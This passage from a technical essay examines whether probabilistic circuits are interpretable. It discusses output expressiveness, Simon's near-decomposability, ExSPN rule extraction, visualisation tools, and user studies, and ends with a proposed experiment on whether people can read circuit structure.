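The mixture helped on the copied tokens and a little on UD-ATIS, but not on the Penn Treebank. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of building and training such mixtures.

The result for the copied tokens supports that explanation, because a mixture should do far better than 5.431. If we join the two matched circuits from the first experiment with weight 0.5 each, the mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the better circuit gives it, so the total loss rises by at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Over 31 predictions, that is about 0.02 per token, so the mixture's loss should be at most about 3.17. The decomposability rule therefore cannot explain a loss of 5.431. Either the circuits in the mixture were weaker than the earlier ones, or something went wrong when they were combined.

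The Penn Treebank result has another possible explanation, which has nothing to do with vtrees.

### Sharp predictions

A probabilistic circuit predicts the next token by averaging a fixed set of distributions, one for each latent state at that position. The text so far changes only the weights of the average. A token can receive more than half the probability only if at least one of these distributions gives it more than half. Each distribution can do this for only one token, so across all preceding texts, a circuit with k states can give more than half the probability to at most k different tokens at a given position.

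The Penn Treebank circuits had eight states and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. At each position, a single circuit could therefore give one token more than half the probability, depending on the context, for at most eight different tokens. A mixture of all nine vtrees could do so for at most 72. This limit may have left little room for a better arrangement of the variables to help.

A Transformer doesn't have this limit. It computes a score for each token and then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. Even a vector of two numbers can select any of 10,000 tokens with near certainty. We can arrange the tokens' directions around a circle, like the pentagon in the experiments on superposition, and point a long enough vector at the one we want.

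Zhao and colleagues tested the two kinds of output separately from the rest of the model. They gave a hidden Markov model, which is a simple probabilistic circuit, a softmax output, and gave a Transformer an output that averages fixed distributions. In both cases the softmax version predicted better, on English words and on two collections of text. With a softmax, the hidden Markov model performed about as well as a small two-layer Transformer on the Penn Treebank, but it fell behind on a larger dataset.

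The hidden Markov model may have improved partly because the softmax version has about twice as many parameters. But the two Transformers were the same size, and the one that averaged fixed distributions did worse even though it had no vtree.

### Whether the readable structure is what limits the model

A single vtree gives a reader one hierarchy of variables for the whole model, but the experiments with copied tokens show that performance can suffer greatly when the hierarchy doesn't fit the data. With ordinary text, the evidence for such a loss is much weaker. On the Penn Treebank, fixed trees hurt the Transformers' performance only a little, and a softmax output removed much of the gap without changing how the hidden Markov model processes the earlier text.

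A designer can also give up the single hierarchy and keep the edit guarantee, because the proof uses only smoothness, decomposability and normalised nodes. A mixture of nine vtrees so has the same guarantee as a single circuit, but a reader has nine hierarchies to compare, and multiplying two of these circuits is harder than multiplying two that share a vtree.

Decomposability itself is harder to give up. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Martens and Medabalimi that some distributions whose marginals are easy to compute still need exponentially large decomposable circuits, so requiring decomposability excludes some useful models. But *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* notes that relaxing decomposability necessarily makes fewer questions easy to answer.

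Using a softmax output also means losing some guarantees. A sum node averages distributions with non-negative weights, which makes its value a probability that a person can interpret but prevents sharp predictions when there are few states. A hidden Markov model with a softmax output predicts text better, but it is no longer a probabilistic circuit, so the method for computing any marginal in one pass no longer applies. Neither does the proof that an edit does not affect the other variables.

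## What it takes to understand a model from its parts

The proof that an edit leaves other variables alone lets a reader predict something about a model without running it, which is one form of understanding. Other forms are working through the model's calculation by hand, saying what each part means, and stating briefly what the whole model computes. A model can allow some of these forms and not others, and the most useful form depends on the reader. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, point out that a doctor with a single patient needs different information from an engineer who checks an image classifier for discrimination.

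### Working through the calculation

A model is "simulatable", in the sense discussed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), if a person can use the input and parameters to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Murdoch and colleagues give the example of a list of seven if-then rules that predicts the risk of a stroke, learned from the records of 12,586 patients. The first rule assigns a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side of the body.

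The rain model is simulatable, since it takes only four multiplications and one addition. In the largest image model in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, a single link between two hidden variables takes 2,048² multiplications, or about 4.2 million. At one per second without breaks, these would take a person about seven weeks, so the model is not simulatable. Both models are decomposable, so the difference comes from their size. Lipton makes the same point about models with a reputation for clarity, noting that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

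A large model may also need little work for a single prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes, but each prediction follows one path. A deterministic probabilistic circuit is similar when we observe every variable. For a wet morning with a late train, the deterministic rain model needs only one multiplication, 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) describes the routing in deterministic models as interpretable. When values are missing, several branches contribute, and the reader has more to calculate.

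### Lipton's "decomposability"

Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This meaning of "decomposability" is different from the disjoint-scope rule.

The disjoint-scope rule does not supply such explanations. A probabilistic circuit still satisfies the rule if we replace all its weights with random ones, so the rule cannot ensure that the weights mean anything. A calculation can also break the rule and be easy to explain. For example, body mass index is a person's weight divided by the square of their height. Written as the product of weight, 1/height and 1/height, it breaks the rule because two factors use height, but each factor has an obvious meaning.

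Lipton warns that even intuitive explanations of single parameters can mislead. For example, a linear model's weight linking vaccination to flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age. A probabilistic circuit that includes age has an advantage here because it can give the probability of flu after vaccination both for one age group and for everyone.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's categories, but describes decomposability as requiring that a person can analyse the components independently. This is closer to what Murdoch and colleagues call modularity. They call a model modular if a person can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction process independently, and they name conditional independence in probabilistic models as one way to achieve this.

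Their main example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, using 46 features of 14,199 patients. It adds up separate functions of single features and of pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies, and g converts the expected value of y to a scale on which the terms add up. Researchers read the terms one at a time and found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. It did so because hospitals had treated patients with asthma so aggressively that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have put these patients in danger.

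Someone who read a probabilistic circuit in the same way could miss this error. If every input node covers one variable, any choice of branches at the sum nodes includes a product node that separates asthma from death, and the two are independent within that product. Their association, like the one between rain and delays, appears only when we compare the children of a sum node.

The circuit's exact marginals make the error easy to find for anyone who thinks to compare the probability of death with and without asthma. A doctor would notice at once that the order is wrong. But reading the circuit's parts may not prompt anyone to make that comparison.

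### Predicting a change and describing the whole

A program can also calculate the derivative of the output with respect to every sum weight, and Ju notes that one pass up the graph and one pass down give all these derivatives exactly. For the probability of rain and a late train, the derivatives with respect to the root's two weights are 0.81 and 0.01. If we move 0.1 of weight from the second product to the first, the probability changes by 0.1(0.81) − 0.1(0.01) = 0.08, from 0.41 to 0.49. This change is exact because the output is linear in the weights of any one sum node.

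This works even in a model that nobody could simulate by hand. But anyone can also predict the effect of a change to a neural network by making the change and running the network again. A prediction shows more understanding if it covers cases that nobody has run. The scope guarantee covers such cases because it holds for every input and every permitted replacement of a node.

The last form of understanding, a short statement of what the model computes, is harder to get from the parts. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, measure it by description length:

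L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation)

The first term on the right is the length of the explanation. The second is the length of the corrections needed to recover what the model does. "The number of ones is even" describes the parity distribution in one short sentence and needs no corrections, while both of its exact circuits have 23 nodes.

An explanation can make the first term small by containing almost no information. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of describing a component as "a mathematical function", which is correct but trivial. "A distribution over these three colour values" is only slightly better. They therefore require each component's explanation to be detailed enough to rebuild the component within some tolerance. A full list of the component's weights would meet this requirement but be about as long as the component itself.

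If every explanation passes with no error, the reader can reconstruct the whole model from the parts. If some error is allowed, its effect depends on the type of node. A sum node averages its children's values, so if each value is within 1% of the truth, the average is too. At product nodes the errors multiply. If 768 factors are each 1% too high, their product is too high by a factor of about 2,000 (1.01⁷⁶⁸). Good descriptions of the parts can therefore give a poor estimate of a whole image's probability.

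### Simon's argument from weak interaction

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives a classic argument that a system is easier to understand when it divides into parts. Its example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

Suppose a building has two equal rooms with two equal cubicles each. The cubicles in the first room start at 30 and 10 degrees, and those in the second at 18 and 10. After a few hours, the first room is close to 20 degrees throughout and the second is close to 14. After several days, the whole building is near 17. During the slow second stage, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures.

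Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only through aggregates, such as the average temperature of a room. We can write his argument about understanding as three premises and a conclusion:

1. In many complex systems, the parts interact more strongly inside than with one another.
2. In such a system, a person can study one part at a time and represent the others by a few aggregates.
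3. People have limited memory and can do only a limited amount of calculation.
4. A hierarchy of weakly interacting parts therefore makes a complex system easier to understand.

Another of Simon's examples shows how much work the second premise can save. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who has to get all ten right at once needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts on average.

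Simon writes that near-decomposability makes a system easier to understand, and that complex systems without it may largely escape our understanding, but he does not claim that near-decomposability is enough for understanding a system.

The third premise is about people, so only experiments with people can test it. We can check the first two for probabilistic circuits because they are about the system.

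### Whether sum nodes leave the interaction weak

Simon's first premise requires the interaction between parts to be weaker than the interaction inside them. The children of a single product node go further, since they do not interact at all. Sum nodes bring the interaction back, and the disjoint-scope rule does not limit its strength. The parity distribution has the opposite pattern from the one Simon requires, because its two pairs of bits share 1 bit of information while the bits within each pair share none.

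In the largest image model, the two sides of a division shared 3.62 bits on average, which is enough to pick one of about 12 equally likely possibilities. Someone who studied only one side would therefore miss a lot.

The photographs themselves contained more than twice as much dependence, so a better model of them would have to connect its parts more strongly, and Simon's argument would apply to it less well.

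Simon also argues that hierarchies are easy to describe because they repeat a few kinds of parts. He describes a square of 64 letters with 35 symbols by naming the blocks that recur in it. A structure without repetition has no description shorter than itself.

A probabilistic circuit repeats three kinds of node, so its graph may have a short description, but its weights may not. Each link between hidden variables in the largest image model has about 4.2 million weights, and the disjoint-scope rule does not require any two links to be alike. A hidden Markov model that uses the same weights at every position in a sentence has much more repetition that a reader can use to understand it.

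### Understood parts in a system nobody understands

Engineers can build a system from parts they understand, in a way they understand, and still not understand the system. For example, they know that a voltage on a transistor's gate controls whether current flows between its other two terminals. They also know how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, write a compiler for the processor, and write a program that trains a neural network. But they don't understand what goes on inside the trained network.

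The engineers in this example still understand the network in some ways. They could in principle do its arithmetic by hand, and they can find the effect of any change by running the network again. But they cannot say what the weights mean or briefly describe what the network computes. People wrote such descriptions for the lower levels, so a programmer can rely on an instruction to add two numbers without thinking about the transistors. Training sets the weights without producing such a description.

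The same gap can exist in a probabilistic circuit. Peharz compares its nodes to Lego bricks because each one builds a larger distribution out of smaller ones. A reader may know how every type of node works and still not know what millions of trained weights represent. More generally, *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes explicit compositional structure as something that "underlies, but doesn't imply, interpretability".

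One reply is that people routinely build manageable systems out of understandable parts. Semiconductor factories have billions of components, the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and military operations can involve millions of people. As the counterexample shows, understanding the parts of a system isn't always enough to understand the whole, but engineers can choose parts and connections for which it is. On this view, the main obstacle is that it may be much easier to build an equally powerful system that nobody understands.

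A sceptic can doubt that anyone understands these large systems well enough to give firm guarantees about them. Another reply accepts the examples but credits good interfaces. A programmer who saves a file needs to know a few commands and can ignore the code that writes to the disk. Even a very large system can stay manageable if its parts affect one another only in a few documented ways. The reply about interfaces seems the strongest of these positions because it explains why the software stays manageable and the trained network does not.

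*Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* defines an interface as whatever translates between two structures, such as the workings of a machine and the wishes of its user. It borrows an example from the design writer Don Norman, whose refrigerator had one control labelled for the freezer and another for the fresh food. The refrigerator had only one thermostat. One control set it, and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each control changed both temperatures.

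The input nodes of the rain model are like the controls that Norman wanted, since changing a distribution over lateness never changes the probability of rain. The root's weights work like the thermostat, because adjusting them changes the probabilities of both rain and a late train.

According to *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, showing people a system's internal structure helps only if that structure is simple. A door handle can show that the door opens with a pull, but even a summary of contract law takes a book. Similarly, a drawing of the rain model's seven nodes is useful, but a drawing of an image model with thousands of states per hidden variable would not be.

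### The interface at a product node and at a sum node

At a product node, each child passes up one number, the probability of the observed values in its scope. The product node uses only this number from each child, whether the child covers one variable or 700. Peharz shows that the conditional distribution of a product is the product of its children's conditional distributions, so observing a variable under one child leaves the other child's distribution unchanged. The number is an excellent interface because its meaning fits in one sentence. However, it describes only what happens within that product, and the reader may not know which of a sum node's products applies.

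At a sum node, the two blocks affect each other through the latent state. If every child factorises over the blocks X and Y, then

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z) / Σ_z P(z) P(x | z)

The observation x affects the result only through the numbers P(x | z), one for each state z. Multiplying them all by the same positive constant doesn't change the result, so only their ratios matter. In the rain model, observing rain gives 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1.

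Simon's second premise therefore holds exactly in one respect. However much detail a block contains, the other block depends on it only through an aggregate. But Simon's aggregate was a single temperature, which people already know how to interpret. With 2,048 states, the aggregate consists of 2,047 ratios, more numbers than the 768 colour values in the whole image crop. It can carry at most 11 bits of information between the blocks, but this small amount of information is spread over a long list of unnamed numbers.

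*Natural Latents* (2025) helps explain why temperature works so much better. It studies latent variables that satisfy mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the parts of a system are independent once we know the variable, and redundancy means that the parts all carry the same information about it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium has both properties, because distant regions of the gas are independent given the temperature, and a thermometer in any region shows the same value. Roughly speaking, such a variable can always be translated between two observers' models, and without further assumptions no other kind of latent variable guarantees this.

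A sum node's state mediates between blocks that all its children separate, but it may lack redundancy. In the rain model, if one person guesses the state from the weather and another guesses it from the train, they disagree on the 18% of mornings when it rains and the train is on time, or it is dry and the train is late.

Modellers can try to give a probabilistic circuit's latent states a meaning from outside the circuit. In latent variable distillation, a second model, often a deep generative network, sorts the training examples into groups, and the circuit learns to use its latent states for those groups. Shao and Liu report that earlier work improved the fit of probabilistic circuits this way, and *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* describes the aim as making the latent variables meaningful. But unless the second model's groups match categories that people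 already use, someone still has to work out what that model has learned.

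## Evidence on whether people can read the decomposition

A sum node's latent states have no names, so a reader of a probabilistic circuit has to work out when each product applies. Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, automate this step with ExSPN, a program that turns a sum-product network into a tree of context-specific independences. Each branch has a condition on the observed variables, such as "it rains", instead of an unnamed state.

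### How ExSPN names a context

1. Rewrite the circuit so that every input node covers one variable. In the worst case, this squares the circuit's size.
2. Send every row of the data down the graph. At a sum node, the row goes only to the child with the largest weighted value, and at a product node it goes to every child. Record which rows reach each product.
3. Delete the sum nodes below the root and connect each product directly to the product above it. Each node of the resulting tree lists its variables, with a bar between the groups that the product separates.
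4. For each branch, train a small decision tree to predict which rows went down it. The variables that matter most for this prediction form the branch's condition.
5. If the tree is too large, cut off the branches that few rows reach.

The paper's example has three yes-or-no variables, Write, Study and Pass. The root of the circuit is a sum node, and its left child is a product that treats all three as independent. An exact description of the rows that reach this product could need 2³ = 8 entries, one for each combination of values. ExSPN replaces that description with the condition "not Write". On the other branch, where Write is true, the product separates Write from Study and Pass but keeps those two together.

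A person can read this tree without knowing what a sum node is, but its statements about Write are empty, because Write has a fixed value on each branch. The informative part is that Study and Pass are independent among those who do not write. (If nobody can pass an exam without writing it, Pass is fixed on that branch too, and this statement is also empty.)

### What the named context loses

ExSPN replaces independence given a latent state with independence given a condition on observed variables. The second can fail even when the first holds exactly.

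The original rain model is an example. In 100 mornings with the model's proportions, the 41 wet mornings with a late train go to the first product, and the 41 dry mornings with a punctual train go to the second. The other 18 are ties, because both products give them a weighted value of 0.045. Suppose the program sends ties to the first product. Its context is then "it rains or the train is late", which covers 59 mornings, and the tree presents rain and lateness as independent on them. But they are dependent, because the train is late on 41 of the 50 wet mornings and on all nine dry ones. If the program instead sends the wet ties to the first product and the dry ties to the second, the context becomes "it rains". Rain and lateness are then independent, but only trivially, because it rains on every morning in the context.

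The decision tree in step 4 adds a second approximation. In their experiments, Karanam and colleagues kept a condition in the reduced set if its precision and recall were both at least 0.7. So a condition they kept may miss up to 30% of the rows in its context, and up to 30% of the rows it selects may fall outside that context.

Some of the resulting errors are systematic. Karanam and colleagues also drew data from three Bayesian networks whose true independences they could compute. One is a textbook network in which a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and John and Mary may call when they hear it. ExSPN extracted 12 independences from the alarm network's data, and ten were correct. Both errors were claims that burglary and earthquake are independent once we know whether the alarm rang. But if the alarm rang, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglary less likely,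 because the earthquake could explain the alarm.

Across the three networks, 42 of 49 extracted independences were correct, and five of the seven errors involve two causes of a known effect. Someone who used the tree to decide whether to call the police would be misled when the effect is known, which is when the decision matters. The test covers the learned circuit and the translation together, so the errors may come from either.

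### Counts of rules in place of readers

The main experiments used 11 datasets: one artificial, nine standard, and one from a clinical study of first pregnancies. The full tree gives one rule for each product node, and the reduced set keeps only the rules that pass the thresholds for precision, recall and number of rows. The table covers six of the datasets.

| Data | Variables | Product nodes | Rules kept | Conditions per kept rule |
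|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7 | 18 | 14 | 5.21 |
| Pregnancy study | 8 | 104 | 31 | 6.55 |
| Abalone | 9 | 194 | 4 | 4.25 |
| NLTCS | 16 | 74 | 19 | 6.32 |
| Mushroom | 23 | 39 | 14 | 4.79 |
| Plants | 70 | 342 | 23 | 6.22 |

Across all 11 datasets, the number of rules falls from 1,466 to 150. Karanam and colleagues prove that the full tree is enough to rebuild the circuit's structure, but this result does not apply to the reduced set. For Abalone, the reduced set has four rules, which tell a reader nothing about the other 190 products.

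Karanam and colleagues used the number of rules, their average length and the size of the reduction as proxies for explainability. They compared their rules with association rules, which have the form "rows with A usually have B". The association rules were much shorter, usually with one to three conditions, but there were often far more of them (10,704 for Mushroom). They conclude that their own sets are much smaller, but in the pregnancy study the association rules were both shorter and fewer, at 21 against 31. The comparison is also hard to interpret because an association and an independence are different kinds of information.

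The pregnancy data include gestational diabetes, age, race, education, body mass index, number of pregnancies and smoking. The tree first branches on diabetes. Body mass index is independent of the other variables among women without diabetes, but depends on age, race and education among women with it. A physician can understand these statements immediately, and a domain expert, David Haas, validated them.

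However, Haas is a co-author, and the paper does not describe how the validation worked. A stronger test would be whether physicians who had not seen the tree could tell the extracted statements from false ones mixed in with them. Karanam and colleagues did not test any readers, so their claim of "superior explainability" rests on the counts and one expert's agreement.

Karanam and colleagues consider a model with hidden variables uninterpretable. They describe their small example tree as significantly easier to read than the circuit it was translated from, even though that circuit covers only three variables. This evidence is specialist opinion, not measurement, but people who work with these models did not expect a physician to read one directly.

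### Pictures of what a node covers

For image data, a reader can look at a node's scope instead of reading a list of variables. *Visualizing and understanding Sum-Product Networks* (Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito, 2016) draws each node by finding an approximately most probable assignment to the pixels in its scope, then colouring those pixels black or white and all other pixels red.

They did this for circuits trained on letters, silhouettes of objects and handwritten digits. For each dataset they drew 27 randomly chosen nodes, nine each with small, medium and large scopes. The small scopes were blobs of pixels, and larger ones looked like contours and parts of shapes. The learning algorithm had no information about which pixels were neighbours, so the recognisable shapes are good evidence that the splits reflect something in the images. Scopes that covered almost the whole image were not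 informative, and smaller circuits showed the hierarchy less clearly.

The researchers themselves judged the shapes recognisable, and they looked at only a tiny part of each model. Their largest circuit for digits has 198,573 edges and about 31,000 sum and product nodes, with 6,172 different scopes. In each model they examined, at least 80% of nodes cover only one to three pixels, which is too few to show much.

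Vergari and colleagues gave the outputs of all sum and product nodes to a linear classifier, which recognised 97.7% of the digits, compared with 90.6% from the raw pixels. Accuracy in deciding whether a shape was convex rose from 53.5% to 84.7%. The nodes contain information about the classes, but the classifier extracts it by combining thousands of numbers at once, which a person cannot do.

The researchers found a problem with one circuit by looking at whole images it generated, without examining any of its parts. The circuit had trouble reproducing the straight sides of rectangles, which suggested that it had missed some relations between pixels.

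### Automatic reports

*DeepNotebooks* (Völcker, Molina and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that learns a sum-product network from a user's table of data and writes an interactive report, which never shows the circuit. The first part of the report covers the distribution of each variable and the dependences between pairs, the second describes clusters of rows, and the third covers how each variable affects predictions of the others. The program uses templates to turn the numbers into sentences. For the rain model, where the correlation between rain and lateness is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64, it might write that the two have a strong positive relationship.

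Most of the report comes from querying the model, and decomposability makes those queries fast to answer. Only the second part uses the circuit's structure directly, by drawing on the clusters under the sum nodes. A user can therefore benefit from the splits at the product nodes without seeing them.

The third part of the report makes comparisons automatically that could help expose errors like the one about asthma in the pneumonia model. By default, however, the program lists only the top five results, so a smaller but dangerous effect could still go unnoticed. Völcker and colleagues let users change this limit and choose which variables to report.

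### Variables that already have names

A split between "colour" and "shape" is easier to understand than one between two sets of pixels. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, therefore give the probabilistic circuit named attributes as its variables. An ordinary neural network looks at an image and estimates the probability of each attribute's values. The probabilistic circuit holds a joint distribution over the attributes and the class. For an image x, the probability of class y is

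P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | a) · P(a₁ | x) · … · P(a_K | x)

where the sum runs over all combinations a = (a₁, …, a_K) of attribute values. The circuit supplies the first factor, and the neural network supplies the others.

Suppose the network gives a traffic sign a 0.9 probability of being red and a 0.8 probability of being round, and the circuit gives "no entry" a probability of 0.95 if the sign is red and round, and zero otherwise. The model's probability of "no entry" is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684. A person can follow this calculation and see which attribute to check if the answer is wrong.

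Chen and colleagues provide two kinds of explanation. The first identifies the combination of attribute values that contributes most to the predicted class. The second is counterfactual and shows whether the model would have been right if certain attribute probabilities had been different. On four image datasets, the model's accuracy was competitive with an ordinary neural network's. Users can also write the circuit from rules they already know instead of learning it from data.

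The formula needs two assumptions, which Chen and colleagues consider mild. The attributes must contain everything in the image that is relevant to the class, and they must be independent of one another once the image is known. The second assumption can fail when an image is unclear. If a blurred sign is equally likely to be a red circle or a blue triangle, then red, blue, circle and triangle each have probability 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities of red and triangle gives 0.25 for a red triangle, although the sign cannot be one.

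The attribute names also come from outside the circuit, because people label the training images with them. The circuit makes the step from attributes to class easier to follow, but the neural network that recognises "red" is as opaque as any other. In the last stage, the network and the circuit are trained together to improve the final prediction, which could weaken the link between an attribute and its name unless the training also keeps the attribute predictions accurate.

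### Size and pruning

Named variables do not help a reader much if the circuit over them is enormous. In the largest image model in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, a dense table linking two hidden variables has 4,194,304 entries. If each of the 563 hidden variables below the root has such a table, the tables together contain about 2.4 billion numbers.

Many of these weights may be unnecessary. Dang and colleagues examined a circuit for handwritten digits with 2.18 million weights and found that 95% were close to zero. They then repeatedly removed the least important edges and retrained the rest, stopping before the training log-likelihood fell by more than 1%. This removed 80% to 98% of the weights, depending on the model. The compressed circuits also fitted the data better than circuits of the same size trained from scratch, so training a large circuit and compressing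 it may be a better way to get a small one.

Removing 98% of the 2.18 million weights would still leave about 44,000. The models in these experiments started with 16 to 128 latent states, so a 2,048-state model might not shrink as much. If it did, each dense table would still have about 84,000 entries.

Dang and colleagues were trying to improve the fit, not to make the circuit readable. After pruning 75% of the weights, they copied every remaining node and added noise to the copied weights, which brought the circuit back to its original size. Repeating this cycle improved predictions on all the image datasets they tested. But the copies start out almost identical to the original nodes, so a reader who has named one state then has to work out how its copy differs.

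### Experiments with transparent models

It is natural to assume that people benefit from seeing inside a model if the model is small enough. In four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with models that predict apartment prices in New York City. (The final version of the paper appeared in 2021.)

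Every participant saw the same eight features of each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms, and the same predictions from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The groups differed only in whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

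In the first experiment, participants saw 12 apartments. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet), and the model made large errors on them.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it significantly more closely when its predictions were good. Participants who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its errors on the unusual apartments. The second experiment replicated these results with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

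In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage in catching errors did not appear. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible weights had distracted people from the unusual apartments. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that these apartments might be outliers. The disadvantage remained for participants who did not get this message. It disappeared for those who did, but visible weights still did not help them catch errors.

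A later analysis of the first two experiments fits the same explanation. Participants who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including those who saw no weights. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

These results bear on probabilistic circuits because a linear regression also divides into parts. Each feature contributes separately to the price, and changing one weight doesn't affect the other contributions. People could use this to predict the output when there were two features, but with eight, seeing the parts seems to have made their predictions worse. A circuit with thousands of nodes would probably be no easier, at least for untrained readers who see all of it at once.

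The participants were laypeople, and an engineer with a week to study a model might do much better. But experience does not remove the problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools. One of the tools displays models that, like the pneumonia model, add up separate functions of the features.

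The kind of complexity also matters. In controlled experiments with laypeople, Lage and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. According to the summary by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people's ability to simulate a model's predictions depended on both its size and its number of "cognitive chunks", which are roughly the units a reader has to keep in mind. If each unnamed latent state counts as a chunk, a hidden variable with 2,048 states is a severe case. ExSPN removes such states but leaves rules with several conditions each, so the number of rules alone isn't enough to judge how hard they are to use.

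### The experiment on probabilistic circuits

Published tests of whether people can read probabilistic circuits are hard to find. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021) surveyed 20 people from different professions on a related kind of model, asking them to compare several ways of presenting a Bayesian network. Eight of them had never heard of such networks. Eleven thought the network diagram gave the most insight, and 13 could not draw a conclusion from a table. Participants repeatedly asked what the arrows and percentages meant. Six comments described the version in words as unnatural and confusing, and automatic reports that use templates may have the same problem.

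The diagram's success may not carry over to a probabilistic circuit, because the circuit's graph mostly shows arithmetic operations instead of named variables and their dependences. The survey also relied on people's opinions of the formats, and someone can find a diagram insightful and still misread it.

A better test could use the design of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Different circuits can represent the same distribution, so researchers could keep every probability fixed and vary only what people see. One group would see a circuit that keeps closely related variables together, a second would see an equivalent circuit that splits them up, a third would see a tree of the kind ExSPN produces, and a fourth would see no structure. All four would have a tool that computes probabilities. The circuits should have about the same number of nodes, since otherwise size could explain the result.

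The participants would then answer questions with known answers:

- Are two named variables independent in a given context?
- If we replace the distribution over one variable, which of these probabilities can change?
- Which relationship in the model is wrong? (The researchers would plant an error like the one about asthma.)

The second question tests whether people can use the guarantee about disjoint scopes. Participants should answer it before they get access to the tool, because otherwise they could compute the probabilities before and after the change.

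Another group could study a small neural network trained to give some of the same conditional probabilities, and a diagram of a neural circuit found in it. They would predict the effect of ablating one component, which would test whether an outsider can use the diagram. Gao and colleagues needed a day for each of their three neural circuits, but they had built the models themselves.

If 60% of one group and 70% of another can answer a question correctly, researchers need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They should recruit people who know the subject of the model as well as people who build such models, because a subject expert may recognise a sensible grouping that a layperson would miss. If readers shown related variables together did no better than readers shown the same variables split up, the choice of hierarchy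 would not have helped them, even if seeing some structure did.
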